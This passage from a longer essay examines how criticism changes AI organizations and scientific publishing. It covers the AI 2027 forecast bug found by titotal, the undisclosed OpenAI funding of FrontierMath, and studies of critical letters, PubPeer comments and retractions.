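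The starting horizon does not appear in the formula. If AI in 2025 could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, the curve would take about 44 months to reach 15 minutes and one more month to reach infinity. A Reddit user ran the full simulation from this starting point. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035, presumably because the other simulations assumed slower growth.

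A curve like this also doesn't show that the model's two main forecasters disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland thought it would need ten years, and the other thought 1.5 months would be enough. If the doublings kept getting shorter, AI would go from the lower mark to the higher one in about eight months. With steady doublings, that would take more than two years.

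titotal accepted that a curve can break down eventually and still be a fair approximation for a while, but wanted a good reason to choose this one. METR's data did not supply it. Another curve with the same number of adjustable parameters fit the 11 data points about as well, and it predicted a horizon of a few months in 2030 instead of an infinite one.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a long reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which argued that an infinite horizon is less absurd than it sounds. The measure compares AI with people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, even if some problems remain too hard for it. If companies ever build such an AI, the curve has to become vertical at some point. The group also thought the nanosecond example was unfair, because an AI that weak should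 start with slower doublings, which would move the whole curve later.

This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't establish when the curve becomes vertical. That depends heavily on the 10% figure, which was chosen without much evidence. Lifland later estimated how hard the doublings would be at different task lengths, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His answers implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last at the lower end of the range and about 30% less at the upper end.

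The group kept the same type of curve for its next model, with a typical figure of 8%, and said it should have given this kind of growth more weight from the start. When a forum reader set the figure to zero in the new model, automated coding did not arrive until 2042. The most important number therefore still depends largely on judgment, and both sides agree that many different curves fit the data.

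The critique had a clearer effect on a less obvious fault. In the model, AI increasingly speeds up AI research. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated the benefit from AI tools at only 3% to 30%. The cause was a bug in how the code moved between two multipliers for research speed, 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. Halfway between them, the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87.

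Fixing this bug alone pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. The group also made changes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. Together, the changes moved the median in the simpler of its two models, with Lifland's estimates, from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Within hours of the critique, Lifland had replied that it would not significantly move the group's overall median, but he later edited the comment to say that it might.

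The group also corrected how it had presented the forecast. A graph on its website looked like output from the model, but it was a separate illustration in which each doubling got 15% easier instead of 10%. The AI Futures Project apologized, added real model runs to the graph, and added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. It also added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year, while its median dates were later. It paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a bounty program for finding errors. The critique had also wrongly accused the group of leaving a number out of its write-up, and titotal apologized after learning that the number was there.

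This counts as a changed practice on the ladder of outcomes. Its link to the critique is better documented than anywhere else in the field, because the group measured the effect of the fix and credited the person who found the problem. The group had published its code and invited criticism, and titotal had been sending it questions for weeks before going public, so much of the improvement probably came from information rather than embarrassment.

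However, publishing the code was not enough by itself to expose all the problems. *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had also run the code and distrusted the unusual curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but who still missed several other problems that titotal found.

Part of the argument was about tone. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the critique's substance but objected to the word "bad" in its title. The AI Futures Project spent part of its reply discussing whether the model deserved that word. Finding the important bug was harder than repeating that the model was bad, and it took a physicist running the simulation backwards.

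### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024, a collection of new, unpublished mathematics problems so hard that the best models solved about 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for support. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and their solutions.

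The following month, an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about OpenAI's involvement. The more than 60 contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most apparently believed only Epoch would use them. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they didn't know about OpenAI's access and would have reconsidered taking part.

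The obvious worry was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do this, and several readers asked why nobody had put that in writing. Others were more worried that OpenAI could test many versions of a model on the same problems and keep the changes that raised the score, which doesn't require training on the answers and which the promise did not clearly exclude. Some readers thought contributors had hoped to help the world notice dangerous progress, and had instead given OpenAI a tool for speeding it up.

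Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized. He said OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier (Fortune, 2025). He wrote on LessWrong that Epoch should have negotiated harder, and that it had told some of the mathematicians it had funding from an AI lab, but had not done so systematically or named OpenAI.

Epoch AI's fuller statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, was less flattering than his account. The contract did require Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement, and Epoch had asked for it before the November announcement. But the contract had never barred Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work. OpenAI also owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and Epoch could not share them with anyone else without written permission.

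Readers had noticed another inconsistency. Besiroglu described a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, which Epoch could use to check OpenAI's results independently, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote on Reddit that this set was still in development. He believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. The statement confirmed that Epoch AI was still finalizing a set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.

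Critics deserve most of the credit for Epoch AI's later disclosures. Epoch says it published the terms on ownership and access because contributors, researchers and the public had raised concerns. The critics did not prompt the first disclosure, since Epoch had thanked OpenAI in its paper weeks before the LessWrong post.

Epoch AI's stated practice is now to tell all contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. This is a changed rule, the fourth rung of the ladder. In the same statement, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned a further set of harder problems, which was an early sign of changed practice. To keep to the rule, Epoch AI will have to refuse contracts that demand secrecy. Outsiders would have trouble spotting a breach because they wouldn't know the contract existed.

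### Claims that outsiders can check

In these cases, critics got the clearest results when both sides could look at the same evidence. Lifland and titotal disagreed about how to forecast AI, but both could run the same code and see that it gave 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland wanted. Shared evidence also made a difference in two posts from Omega's series. When readers challenged Omega's comparison with earlier research on adversarial training, Omega could make the claim more accurate, but when they challenged its account of the atmosphere at Constellation, it could only make the claim vaguer or remove it.

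Testimony can still be valuable. The FrontierMath complaint began with an insider's testimony about what contributors had been told, which outsiders could not have established alone. The complaint succeeded because it concerned a specific fact that Epoch could confirm and could hardly deny, since dozens of mathematicians knew what they had been told. Claims about an unhealthy culture can rarely be settled this way. An organization can release a contract, but it can't publish details of why it dismissed someone without violating that person's privacy, even if those details would clear the organization.

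Critics of management could still make their claims easier to check. Omega reported that trial periods lasted up to four months, which was specific enough for Redwood to confirm or dispute. Omega also proposed a standard length for trials, and a later applicant could check whether Redwood had set one. Redwood's only response to the more general charge that its leaders did not make work culture a priority was a private denial, which Omega noted in the post.

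Technical criticism probably has a smaller advantage than the record suggests, though. The AI Futures Project could publish the old and new dates of its forecast, but a manager who starts treating staff better after reading a critique has no comparable number to publish and may not want to admit that anything was wrong. Burnout and unfair dismissals can also do more harm than a bug in a forecast. The criticism of Redwood and Conjecture has no documented effect, which could mean that it failed or that it worked in ways outsiders couldn't see.

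## What happens to scientific papers after they are criticized

Case histories mostly leave out critics who were ignored. Scientific criticism is better documented. Journals and websites publish thousands of dated critiques of particular papers, and databases show how often researchers cited each paper afterwards and whether its journal corrected it. We can therefore count the critiques that failed as well as those that succeeded.

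Post-publication review is criticism of a paper after it has come out. It can be formal, such as a critical letter (a short paper that a journal publishes to criticize another paper), or informal, such as an anonymous comment on a website. Researchers who study letters have mostly looked at whether other scientists took notice, while those who study website comments have looked at whether editors did.

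### Critical letters in leading journals

For *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024), Chen, Murray and colleagues collected 3,144 critical letters about 2,788 papers. The letters appeared in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* (the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences), *Physical Review Letters* and five more specialized physics journals. Editors or reviewers usually vet such letters, and the criticized authors often publish a reply, so if criticism has measurable effects anywhere in science, it should have them here.

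One of the researchers read 214 recent letters from the three general journals to check that they were criticism. A letter counted as criticism if it cast doubt on at least one claim in the paper. That was true of 95% of the letters in *Science*, 90% in *Nature* and about three-quarters in *PNAS*. Two-thirds of the letters in *Science* and *Nature* also included new evidence, such as a repeat of the original analysis with different assumptions. The check did not establish whether the critics were right, and it counted an objection to a side issue the same as an objection to the main finding.

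Critics disproportionately write letters about highly cited papers. Chen and colleagues ranked papers against others in the same journal and field by the citations they received in their first three years. If critics chose papers at random, the average criticized paper would be at the 50th percentile. The actual average was 67.7 in *PNAS*, 67.0 in *Nature* and 66.2 in *Science*, but only 54.2 in *Physical Review Letters*.

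Chen and colleagues think highly cited papers draw more critical letters mainly because more readers means more chances for someone to spot a fault. If so, obscure papers may have just as many faults but get no letters about them. Other possible explanations are that editors prefer to print letters about well-known papers, or that bold papers attract both citations and critics. But fame is far from the whole explanation. A model using only a paper's early citations and year of publication scored 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, at predicting which *PNAS* papers would get a letter, and 0.03 for *Physical Review Letters*.

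To measure what a letter does to a paper, you need to know how its citations would have grown without one. Chen and colleagues estimated this by pairing criticized papers with similar uncriticized ones:

1. For each criticized paper with at least five citations, they looked for uncriticized papers from the same journal and broad field. The papers had to come from the same quarter of the year and be no more than a year apart.
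2. They kept the papers that had almost the same number of citations when the letter appeared, within 5% on a logarithmic scale.
3. They chose the closest match.
4. For both papers, they divided total citations three years after the letter by total citations at the time of the letter.

Suppose both papers have 10 citations when the letter comes out, and the uncriticized one has 40 three years later, a ratio of 4. If the letter halved the criticized paper's new citations, that paper would gain 15 instead of 30, for a total of 25 and a ratio of 2.5.

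Depending on the journal, 75% to 87% of eligible papers had a match. Criticized papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review Letters* did not differ significantly from their matches. In the specialized physics journals, criticized papers seem to have gained slightly more citations than their matches, but chance could easily explain the difference.

The researchers also compared authors' output and citations in the five years before and after a letter and found no clear effect on either. This result is weaker because they could match only 10% to 27% of first authors with a similar author.

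The matching can't account for how careful or provocative a paper is. It also compares total citations rather than how quickly papers are gaining them. A provocative paper that is just becoming famous may attract a letter and a surge of citations together, and the surge could hide any damage from the letter. Chen and colleagues also left out papers that were later retracted, so some of the most damaging letters may be missing.

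The *Nature* comparison also includes only 143 pairs. When the researchers allowed looser matches on citations, they found a significant difference in *Nature*, with the criticized papers apparently doing worse. This was one of many tests and may be a fluke, but a modest penalty in *Nature* is still possible.

Few people seem to notice the letters. In the first few years, about 10% of the papers that cited a criticized article in the three general journals also cited the letter about it. The share was about 15% in the physics journals, and it fell over time in all the journals. Papers that cited both tended to be on topics close to the original, so specialists were more likely to know about the dispute. Chen and colleagues conclude that most people citing a criticized paper had never seen the letter. They can't rule out that some had read it and were unconvinced, or were citing the paper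 for something the critic hadn't disputed.

### Rebuttals in fisheries science and economics

A much smaller study had already found the same neglect in fisheries science. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011) describes how Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn counted 2,982 citations of seven widely cited papers and 323 citations of the 24 rebuttals to them. The average original received 17 times as many citations per year as the average rebuttal. About 8% of the papers that cited a rebuttal treated it as support for the original claim.

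*Is something fishy going on?* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011) pointed out that all seven papers had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, so these were prominent disputes. But seven papers in one field are a small sample, and Hilborn had a stake in whether people read rebuttals because he had written some himself.

Branch later showed why citation counts are a crude way to judge whether a claim has survived criticism. A 2006 paper by Boris Worm and others projected that all the world's fisheries would collapse by 2048. The press release highlighted the projection, and ten rebuttals followed. *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (Branch, 2013) examined 664 papers that cited the 2006 paper and found that only 11% mentioned the projection. The other 89% could have cited it for its other findings, even if their authors rejected the projection.

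*Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examined all 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published on its own papers between 2010 and 2020. Most of the comments reanalyzed the original data. The comments averaged seven citations a year, while the original papers averaged 74 a year after the comments came out. To judge how much each criticism mattered, the researchers read every comment, assessed whether anyone citing the original ought to cite the comment too, and also asked the authors on both sides. They found no drop in citations to the original even where a comment raised substantive problems.

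They looked for a drop by eye on graphs of yearly citations, so they could have missed a small one. But even experts writing in the field's leading journals usually neglected the comments. In the *Review* and two prominent sister journals, only 41 of 205 references to the original papers came with a reference to the comment.

Ankel-Peters and colleagues also found that critics and original authors often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood. In those cases, it is unclear what the correction should have been, so you can't call it a failure of science when citations stay the same.

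Comments have also become rarer, falling from more than 10% of the journal's papers in the 1980s to 2–3% recently. Two former editors, Orley Ashenfelter and Robert Moffitt, suspected that comments do little for a researcher's career. People who propose that AI conferences publish critiques in a separate track have made the same argument.

According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, psychology papers continued to be cited at a similar rate after later studies contradicted their results, but slightly fewer of those citations were positive and slightly more were negative.

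### How often editors act

Readers can stop citing a criticized paper, but the journal that published it can do more. It can publish a correction, warn readers with an "expression of concern" while it investigates, or retract the paper. The best evidence on how often journals do this comes from PubPeer, a website launched in 2012 where people can comment on published papers, anonymously if they wish.

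In *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023) took 17,244 papers discussed on PubPeer, sorted them by type of complaint, and checked whether the journal had issued any notice about them.

| Complaint on PubPeer | Papers | Share with a notice from the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing fraud, such as plagiarism or fake peer review | 1,698 | 29.4% |
| Honest errors | 408 | 21.1% |
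| Manipulated data or images | 10,989 | 20.5% |
| Flawed methods | 1,195 | 19.2% |
| Missing information | 284 | 8.1% |
| Disagreement about methods or interpretation | 2,539 | 4.3% |

The first four kinds of complaint allege a fault that a journal should correct if it is real. Journals had issued notices for 21.5% of the 14,290 papers in those categories. They responded to manipulation no more often than to honest errors, although manipulation is usually much more serious. About half of the notices for manipulation were only corrections, so the paper stayed in the literature, often with a replacement image. Some of those cases were probably innocent mix-ups.

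The 21.5% figure may make journals look worse than they are. Some of the comments are wrong, and some investigations had not finished, since retractions came an average of 541 days after the comment. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós estimated that 34% of the suspect papers published in 2019 would eventually get a notice, but their estimate assumes that a linear trend continues.

The figure may also overstate PubPeer's influence, because a journal can correct a paper without knowing about the comment. Researchers reported at the Peer Review Congress that editors who were unaware of PubPeer posts about their articles had issued three corrections and two expressions of concern.

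Journals differ widely in how often they act on suspect papers. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* issued notices for 38% of its suspect papers and *Oncotarget* for 13%. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) examined 46,087 retractions and found that publishers differ even more in how often they retract. Elsevier had retracted about 4 of every 10,000 papers it had published and Hindawi 320. The ACM, a computing society that describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", had retracted 354 papers, all but a handful of them related to a single incident.

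The total number of retractions is a poor guide to how well journals respond to critics. Retractions passed 10,000 in 2023, double the figure for 2020, but *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account, notes that Hindawi alone retracted more than 8,000 papers in a mass cleanup.

PubPeer comments seem to identify faults that ordinary academic writing doesn't mention. The data for *Self-correction of science* (Bordignon, 2020) cover 72,069 articles, mainly from engineering and three selected journals. Bordignon analyzed the 45,811 that had been cited at least once. Papers that journals had corrected or retracted were no more likely than others to have been contradicted in later articles, but they had more PubPeer comments. Researchers may be more willing to accuse a colleague anonymously. Part of the difference, though, comes from people posting on PubPeer to record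 retractions that have already happened.

In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who blogs as deevybee (2026), examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. She had expected 10% to 20% of them to have a PubPeer comment from before the journal acted, and found that 58% did. Ten prolific commenters were the first to flag 27% of the 800.

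Most retractions of famous papers follow a comment, but this is consistent with the low response rate because most comments don't lead to a retraction. *PubPeer and Self-Correction of Science* (Maddi, Monneau and colleagues, 2023) found that journals had retracted only 5% of 93,563 papers discussed on PubPeer. Bishop didn't report how many equally famous papers have comments and no retraction, so it's hard to tell how strongly a comment predicts a retraction, let alone how often it causes one.

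The cause is clearer when critics keep track of what happens. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues set out to review treatments for a type of bleeding around the brain (*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, 2025). So many treatments appeared to work in animals that the researchers became suspicious and checked all 608 papers for images reused to represent different experiments. They judged 243 papers to be problematic. Other users of PubPeer, a site devoted to finding faults in papers, had identified only five of these before the systematic search.

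The team reported the problems on PubPeer under a member's own name and wrote to the journals. By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the papers, retracted 19 and issued expressions of concern about seven. The team traced 46 of the corrections and 16 of the retractions to its own reports. But in nine of the 55 corrected papers, the correction left some of the problems in place or the team found new ones, so the number of corrections overstates how many papers were fixed.

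### Telling the public or only the journal

Legal threats accidentally created a comparison between public and private criticism. In 2012 the biologist Paul Brookes anonymously ran a blog that exposed suspicious data, mostly in the life sciences. He published complaints about 274 papers before the threats forced him to close the site in January 2013. He had also received complaints about another 223 papers but never published them. Anonymous correspondents had sent him both sets and copied in the journals or the authors' employers.

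*Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* (Brookes, 2014) compared papers whose suspicious images had been publicized online with papers that had been flagged only in private. By December 2013, journals had corrected or retracted 23% of the publicized papers and 3.1% of the others. The two groups had similar numbers of suspicious images per paper and came from similarly prominent journals. Publicity also seemed to make journals look at the rest of a laboratory's work. Among laboratories with at least one corrected or retracted paper, journals had corrected or retracted an average of 62% of a laboratory's flagged papers in the publicized group and 27% in the private group.

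The sevenfold difference probably overstates the effect of publicity. The privately criticized papers were almost three years older on average, and journals may be less willing to reopen old cases. Journals also had less time to act on these papers, because the complaints arrived later. And Brookes couldn't confirm that every journal had received the complaint, so some may not have acted because they didn't know about it.

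Private complaints can work if the critic is patient. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025) covers 891 papers, most of them clinical trials, that the researchers considered untrustworthy and reported to editors and publishers. They wrote again if they heard nothing for six months. By April 2024, editors had decided 263 cases, and 86% of those decisions were retractions or expressions of concern. The estimated median wait for a decision was 38 months.

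The results differ a lot by the age of the complaint. Of the 62 papers that the team first raised in 2020, 44 had been retracted or had an expression of concern by April 2024, compared with only 16 of the 199 raised in 2023. The team may have started with the clearest cases, but much of the difference is probably because journals had more time to respond to the older complaints. Brookes followed his private complaints for only about a year, so publicity may have sped up some corrections that would have come anyway.

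Slow responses to criticism also do harm. Shivantha and colleagues mention guidelines on a device for caesarean births that were based largely on one trial. The journal retracted the trial five years after critics first raised concerns, and the guidelines changed only after that.

| Study | How critics raised the fault | Papers | Corrected, retracted or given an expression of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
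| Ortega and Delgado-Quirós | PubPeer | 14,290 | 21.5% |
| Aquarius and colleagues | PubPeer and letters to journals | 243 | 33% |
| Brookes, public set | Blog and private complaints | 274 | 23% |
| Brookes, private set | Private complaints only | 223 | 3.1% |
| Shivantha and colleagues | Repeated private complaints | 891 | 26% |

### How far papers resemble organizations

Criticizing an AI company can be worthwhile despite the findings of the citation studies. A published paper's text is fixed, and its authors can ignore a critical letter while people who never saw the letter keep citing the paper. A company depends on customers, staff and regulators, who can penalize it for ignoring a complaint. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all released better products within months of the Gender Shades audit.

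Citations also measure a paper's reputation and influence, but they are little evidence of how its authors work. If an author reads a critical letter and designs the next experiment more carefully, that change does not appear in the citation counts. After the dispute over the 2048 projection, Worm and Hilborn debated each other on the radio and then worked together on a study of the world's fisheries, published in 2009. The criticism seems to have influenced what both of them did next, even though the original paper remained heavily cited.

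The studies of editors are a closer comparison because a journal is an organization, with staff and a reputation to protect. Bishop says publishers are reluctant to retract papers because a retraction may embarrass them, authors may sue, and the checks take a lot of work. AI companies also worry about embarrassment, lawsuits, and cost when someone finds a fault in their work.

We can't use the response rates in the table to predict how often AI companies will act on a complaint. A journal has to judge work by other people, who usually object, whereas a company can correct its own work without persuading anyone outside. When OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts the day after publishing them, it was both author and publisher, and the error was easy to confirm. But a company that delays a model may lose a large part of its income, while a journal that retracts a paper loses one article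 out of thousands.

Journals took years to act on many duplicated images, even though anyone can check for duplication by comparing the published images. They responded to only 4.3% of the papers where the complaint was a disagreement about methods or interpretation. That may be reasonable, since scientists are supposed to disagree, but many disputes about AI safety are of this kind, such as whether a company has set a danger threshold too high.

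Time also matters more for AI companies. A journal that takes three years to decide about a paper can still correct it, but an AI company will probably have replaced the criticized model by then. A critic therefore needs the company to do better with its next model. None of these studies tested the equivalent in science, which is whether criticized authors repeated the same mistake in later papers.

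## Whether attention finds the serious faults

In Brookes's comparison, journals acted on a far larger share of the papers whose problems appeared online than of those whose problems critics had reported only in private. If journals respond to publicity, it matters which papers get it. Attention metrics count how often news outlets, blogs and social media users mention a paper. Firms such as Altmetric collect these counts for millions of papers, so researchers can check whether the attention goes to the papers with serious faults.

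A paper that specialists rely on can go almost unnoticed on social media. In an analysis of more than 62,000 papers, citation counts and tweet counts were not correlated.

### Heavy coverage and faster retraction

One group of researchers gathered 15,461 retracted articles, along with 15,642 news mentions, 6,588 blog mentions and 404,082 X posts about them. They compared articles that had drawn heavy attention before retraction with articles that had drawn none. Famous authors and leading journals get more coverage, and editors may also treat them differently, so the researchers matched articles on broad field, year of publication, the journal's citation rate and the citations of the article's most cited author.

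Journals retracted articles sooner if the articles had heavy news coverage or heavy attention on X. They also tended to retract heavily blogged articles sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggested that they had too few heavily blogged articles to detect an effect. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the matched comparison included 291 of these articles and only 169 with heavy news coverage.

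The heavily covered articles also had different faults, and some faults take journals longer to deal with than others. (Some articles had several reasons for retraction, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.)

| Reason for retraction | Heavy news coverage | No news coverage | Average days from publication to retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 60.9% | 32.0% | 783 |
| Plagiarism | 0.6% | 5.1% | 820 |
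| Ethical issues | 5.9% | 4.3% | 857 |
| Authorship issues | 1.8% | 4.1% | 904 |
| Unknown or unclassifiable | 22.5% | 28.6% | 1,006 |
| Falsification and manipulation | 6.5% | 16.8% | 1,142 |
| Self-plagiarism | 4.1% | 17.9% | 1,291 |

If every retraction took the average time for its reason (last column), articles with heavy news coverage would take about 880 days and those with none about 990. This difference of about 110 days would come entirely from the mix of reasons. The same calculation gives about 60 days for X. Some of the faster retraction that looks like a response to public scrutiny is therefore probably due to mistakes being quicker to resolve than fraud.

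The table also suggests that news coverage did not favor the worst conduct. Journals retracted 6.5% of the heavily covered articles for falsification or manipulation, compared with 16.8% of the others. This is weak evidence about severity, because an honest mistake in a paper that doctors rely on can do more harm than invented data in a little-read paper.

It isn't clear that the coverage was about the faults. The researchers inferred that reporters were probably discussing problems, because a program that scores the emotional tone of words found negative mentions in the news coverage of 151 of the 169 articles. But such a program can score a story about cancer deaths as negative even when the reporter accepts everything in the paper.

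The study's main limitation is that it includes only retracted papers. Suppose critics attack 1,000 papers and journals quickly retract 50 of them, while the other 950 are sound. The study would include only the 50. It would include the same 50 if critics had attacked no other papers, even though their precision would then be 100% instead of 5%. A study of retracted papers can show whether attention speeds up the correction of bad work, but not how much good work critics also attack.

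In the working paper *Bad Science*, Alabrese (2022) concludes that media coverage can influence whether a journal retracts a paper, as well as when. That would make coverage more useful, but it would also mean that an equally bad paper with no coverage is more likely to stay in the literature.

Even in a single case, it can be hard to tell what led a journal to investigate. Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction* (2026) describes a paper in the *Journal of Population Economics* whose critics wrote to the journal and posted on X. According to a report summarizing the journal's findings, the journal began to investigate after receiving the critics' objections. The editors separately said they had opened an internal investigation after the paper's author complained of an extensive attack on social media. If the editors' account is right, the posts mattered partly because they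 upset the author enough that he contacted the journal himself.

### Citations after a retraction

A retraction is supposed to stop people from relying on a paper, but it isn't clear that publicity helps. In the study of 15,461 articles, yearly citations rose for papers that received heavy news coverage after retraction and hardly changed for papers without coverage. In the study's model, the ratio of later to earlier citations was about 1.9 times as high for the covered papers.

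Some of these citations probably warned readers about the retracted paper or used it as an example of bad research. The study didn't separate them from citations by people who still believed the findings. News outlets had covered the retraction notices of 114 of the 144 papers, but most researchers don't see the coverage of most retractions. Someone who downloaded a paper years earlier may never look at the journal's page again.

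Two other studies suggest the opposite. Alabrese found that papers that were popular in the media at publication lost many citations after retraction, and that their authors published less afterwards. The remaining citations also became more accurate. *Retraction Models and Data* (2026) reports that highly cited papers lose more citations after retraction than obscure ones, and that their retractions get more attention. This fits an earlier theoretical model of how news spreads through a network of scientists, in which people have more reason to pass on a retraction if the original finding is widely known. A famous result should therefore be easier to retract than an obscure one.

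The disagreement may come partly from when the attention arrived. Alabrese studied papers that were popular when they came out, whereas the rise in citations was among papers that made the news after retraction. A retraction that makes the news is often a scandal, and people have a reason to cite a paper involved in a scandal even if they don't believe it. I find that explanation plausible, but none of the three studies tests it.

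### Most readers have gone before the retraction

*Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers* (Peng, Romero and Horvát, 2021) compares each of 3,851 retracted papers with five unretracted papers from the same journal, published within two years of the retracted paper, with a similar number of authors and a similarly well-cited lead author. In the first six months after publication, the retracted papers got more mentions than the matched papers on social media, in the news, on blogs, and in reference sources such as Wikipedia.

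The retracted papers' lead was proportionally larger in the news than on social media. Editors and science reporters seem to have been at least as drawn to weak work as people posting on Twitter were, though they might be expected to filter it out better. Peng and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that exaggerated or mistaken results attract readers because they are often more exciting than correct ones. The other is that papers with many readers get more scrutiny, as Chen and colleagues suggested about the targets of critical letters.

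By the time journals retracted a paper, hardly anyone was still discussing its findings. About 80% of the retracted papers had no mentions in the two months before retraction, and about 94% had none in the last month. Mentions rose again afterwards, but people were discussing the retraction. Peng and colleagues conclude that retraction does little to reduce online attention to bad papers, because little attention remains by then.

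This is compatible with the finding that coverage speeds up retraction. Coverage in the first few weeks could prompt an investigation that the journal finishes a year or more later. The Journalist's Resource summarizes another study, in which the median gap between publication and retraction was 457 days. The most popular papers in that study got 2.5 times as much attention before retraction as after. Attention can therefore help correct the record even if the correction doesn't reach the people who read the original claim. AI companies announce many of their results on launch day, and a correction months later would probably have the same problem.

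Most early attention contains no judgment of the work. Peng and colleagues had people read the tweets that contained words associated with doubt or criticism. These readers classified fewer than 1,200 of 42,789 tweets from before the retractions as critical, or less than 3%. The share was higher for retracted papers than for papers that weren't retracted, especially five or six months after publication. But papers with a larger share of critical tweets did not get noticeably more or less coverage elsewhere, so the doubts on Twitter don't seem to have influenced what journalists reported.

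*Online Engagement with Retracted Articles* (Dambanemuya, Vincent and colleagues, 2024) found that the additional attention to retracted papers came especially from members of the public and from bots, many of which exist to post links to new research without comment. A large count of mentions may therefore be a very poor guide to what qualified readers think. The paper also cites research showing that retractions for misconduct attract much more attention online than retractions for error. The early news coverage went mostly to papers with mistakes, so people online may become most interested in fraud only after someone else has exposed it.

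### Critical tweets as an early warning

Counting only critical posts should work better than counting all posts. In a small test described in LSE (2021), Haunschild and Bornmann examined tweets about three retracted COVID-19 papers. For two of them, people on Twitter had described the problems before the retraction. But these were famous papers on an urgent subject, and most papers never get that many expert readers.

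Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Can social media provide early warning of retraction?*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They started with 2,387 articles from 2019 that were later retracted, only 712 of which had an original tweet about them before retraction. They matched retracted articles with unretracted ones from the same journal and year that had about as many tweets, and two of the researchers read all 7,188 remaining tweets. Before retraction, 8.3% of the retracted articles had received at least one critical tweet, compared with 1.5% of the unretracted ones.

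That is a big difference, but a critical tweet would make a poor alarm because retraction is so rare. The journals in the study had published 213,320 other articles that year that people tweeted about and that were not retracted. If 1.5% of those also drew a critical tweet, there would be about 3,200 false alarms, against about 59 articles that journals did retract. The table applies the same arithmetic to stricter alarms. Precision is the share of flagged articles that journals retracted, and recall is the share of all 2,387 retracted articles that the alarm would have caught.

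| Critical tweets needed | Retracted articles flagged | Other articles flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 59 | 3,200 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 2 or more | 26 | 1,280 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 10 or more | 7 | 213 | 3.2% | 0.3% |

These are my rough estimates, and the true precision could be higher. The unretracted articles that the researchers read had as many tweets as the retracted ones, but an ordinary article probably has fewer, and so fewer chances to attract a critical one. Some flagged articles may also have serious faults that journals haven't acted on. The last row is especially uncertain because it depends on about one article in the comparison group.

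Still, an editor with time to check only a few papers would do better to start with the flagged ones, which are about five times as likely to be retracted as a tweeted article picked at random. The alarm's low recall is a worse weakness. About 97% of the retracted articles had no critical tweet that the alarm could detect before the retraction, and a stricter alarm would miss even more. An editor who took silence on Twitter as a sign that a paper was sound would therefore miss nearly all the articles that were later retracted.

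Software doesn't solve the problem. Zheng, Fu and Fang (2023) trained programs to predict retractions from tweets, and the predictions were right 57% to 60% of the time on matched groups of papers, where guessing would be right about half the time. In the 2025 study, the best of three small language models found 69% of the tweets that human readers considered critical, but about half the tweets it flagged were not critical of the paper. Some of those criticized something else, such as how the press had reported the paper. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

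Even with a better model, people would still disagree about what counts as criticism. Before discussing their disagreements, the two human readers marked 403 tweets as critical between them, but both chose only 178 of these. They agreed on more than 96% of all the tweets mainly because most were obviously harmless. Zheng and colleagues also point out that people can attack sound research for ideological reasons, as some do with climate science. Critics of AI companies have strong views too, so a count of angry posts about a company would reflect those views as well as actual faults.

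### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

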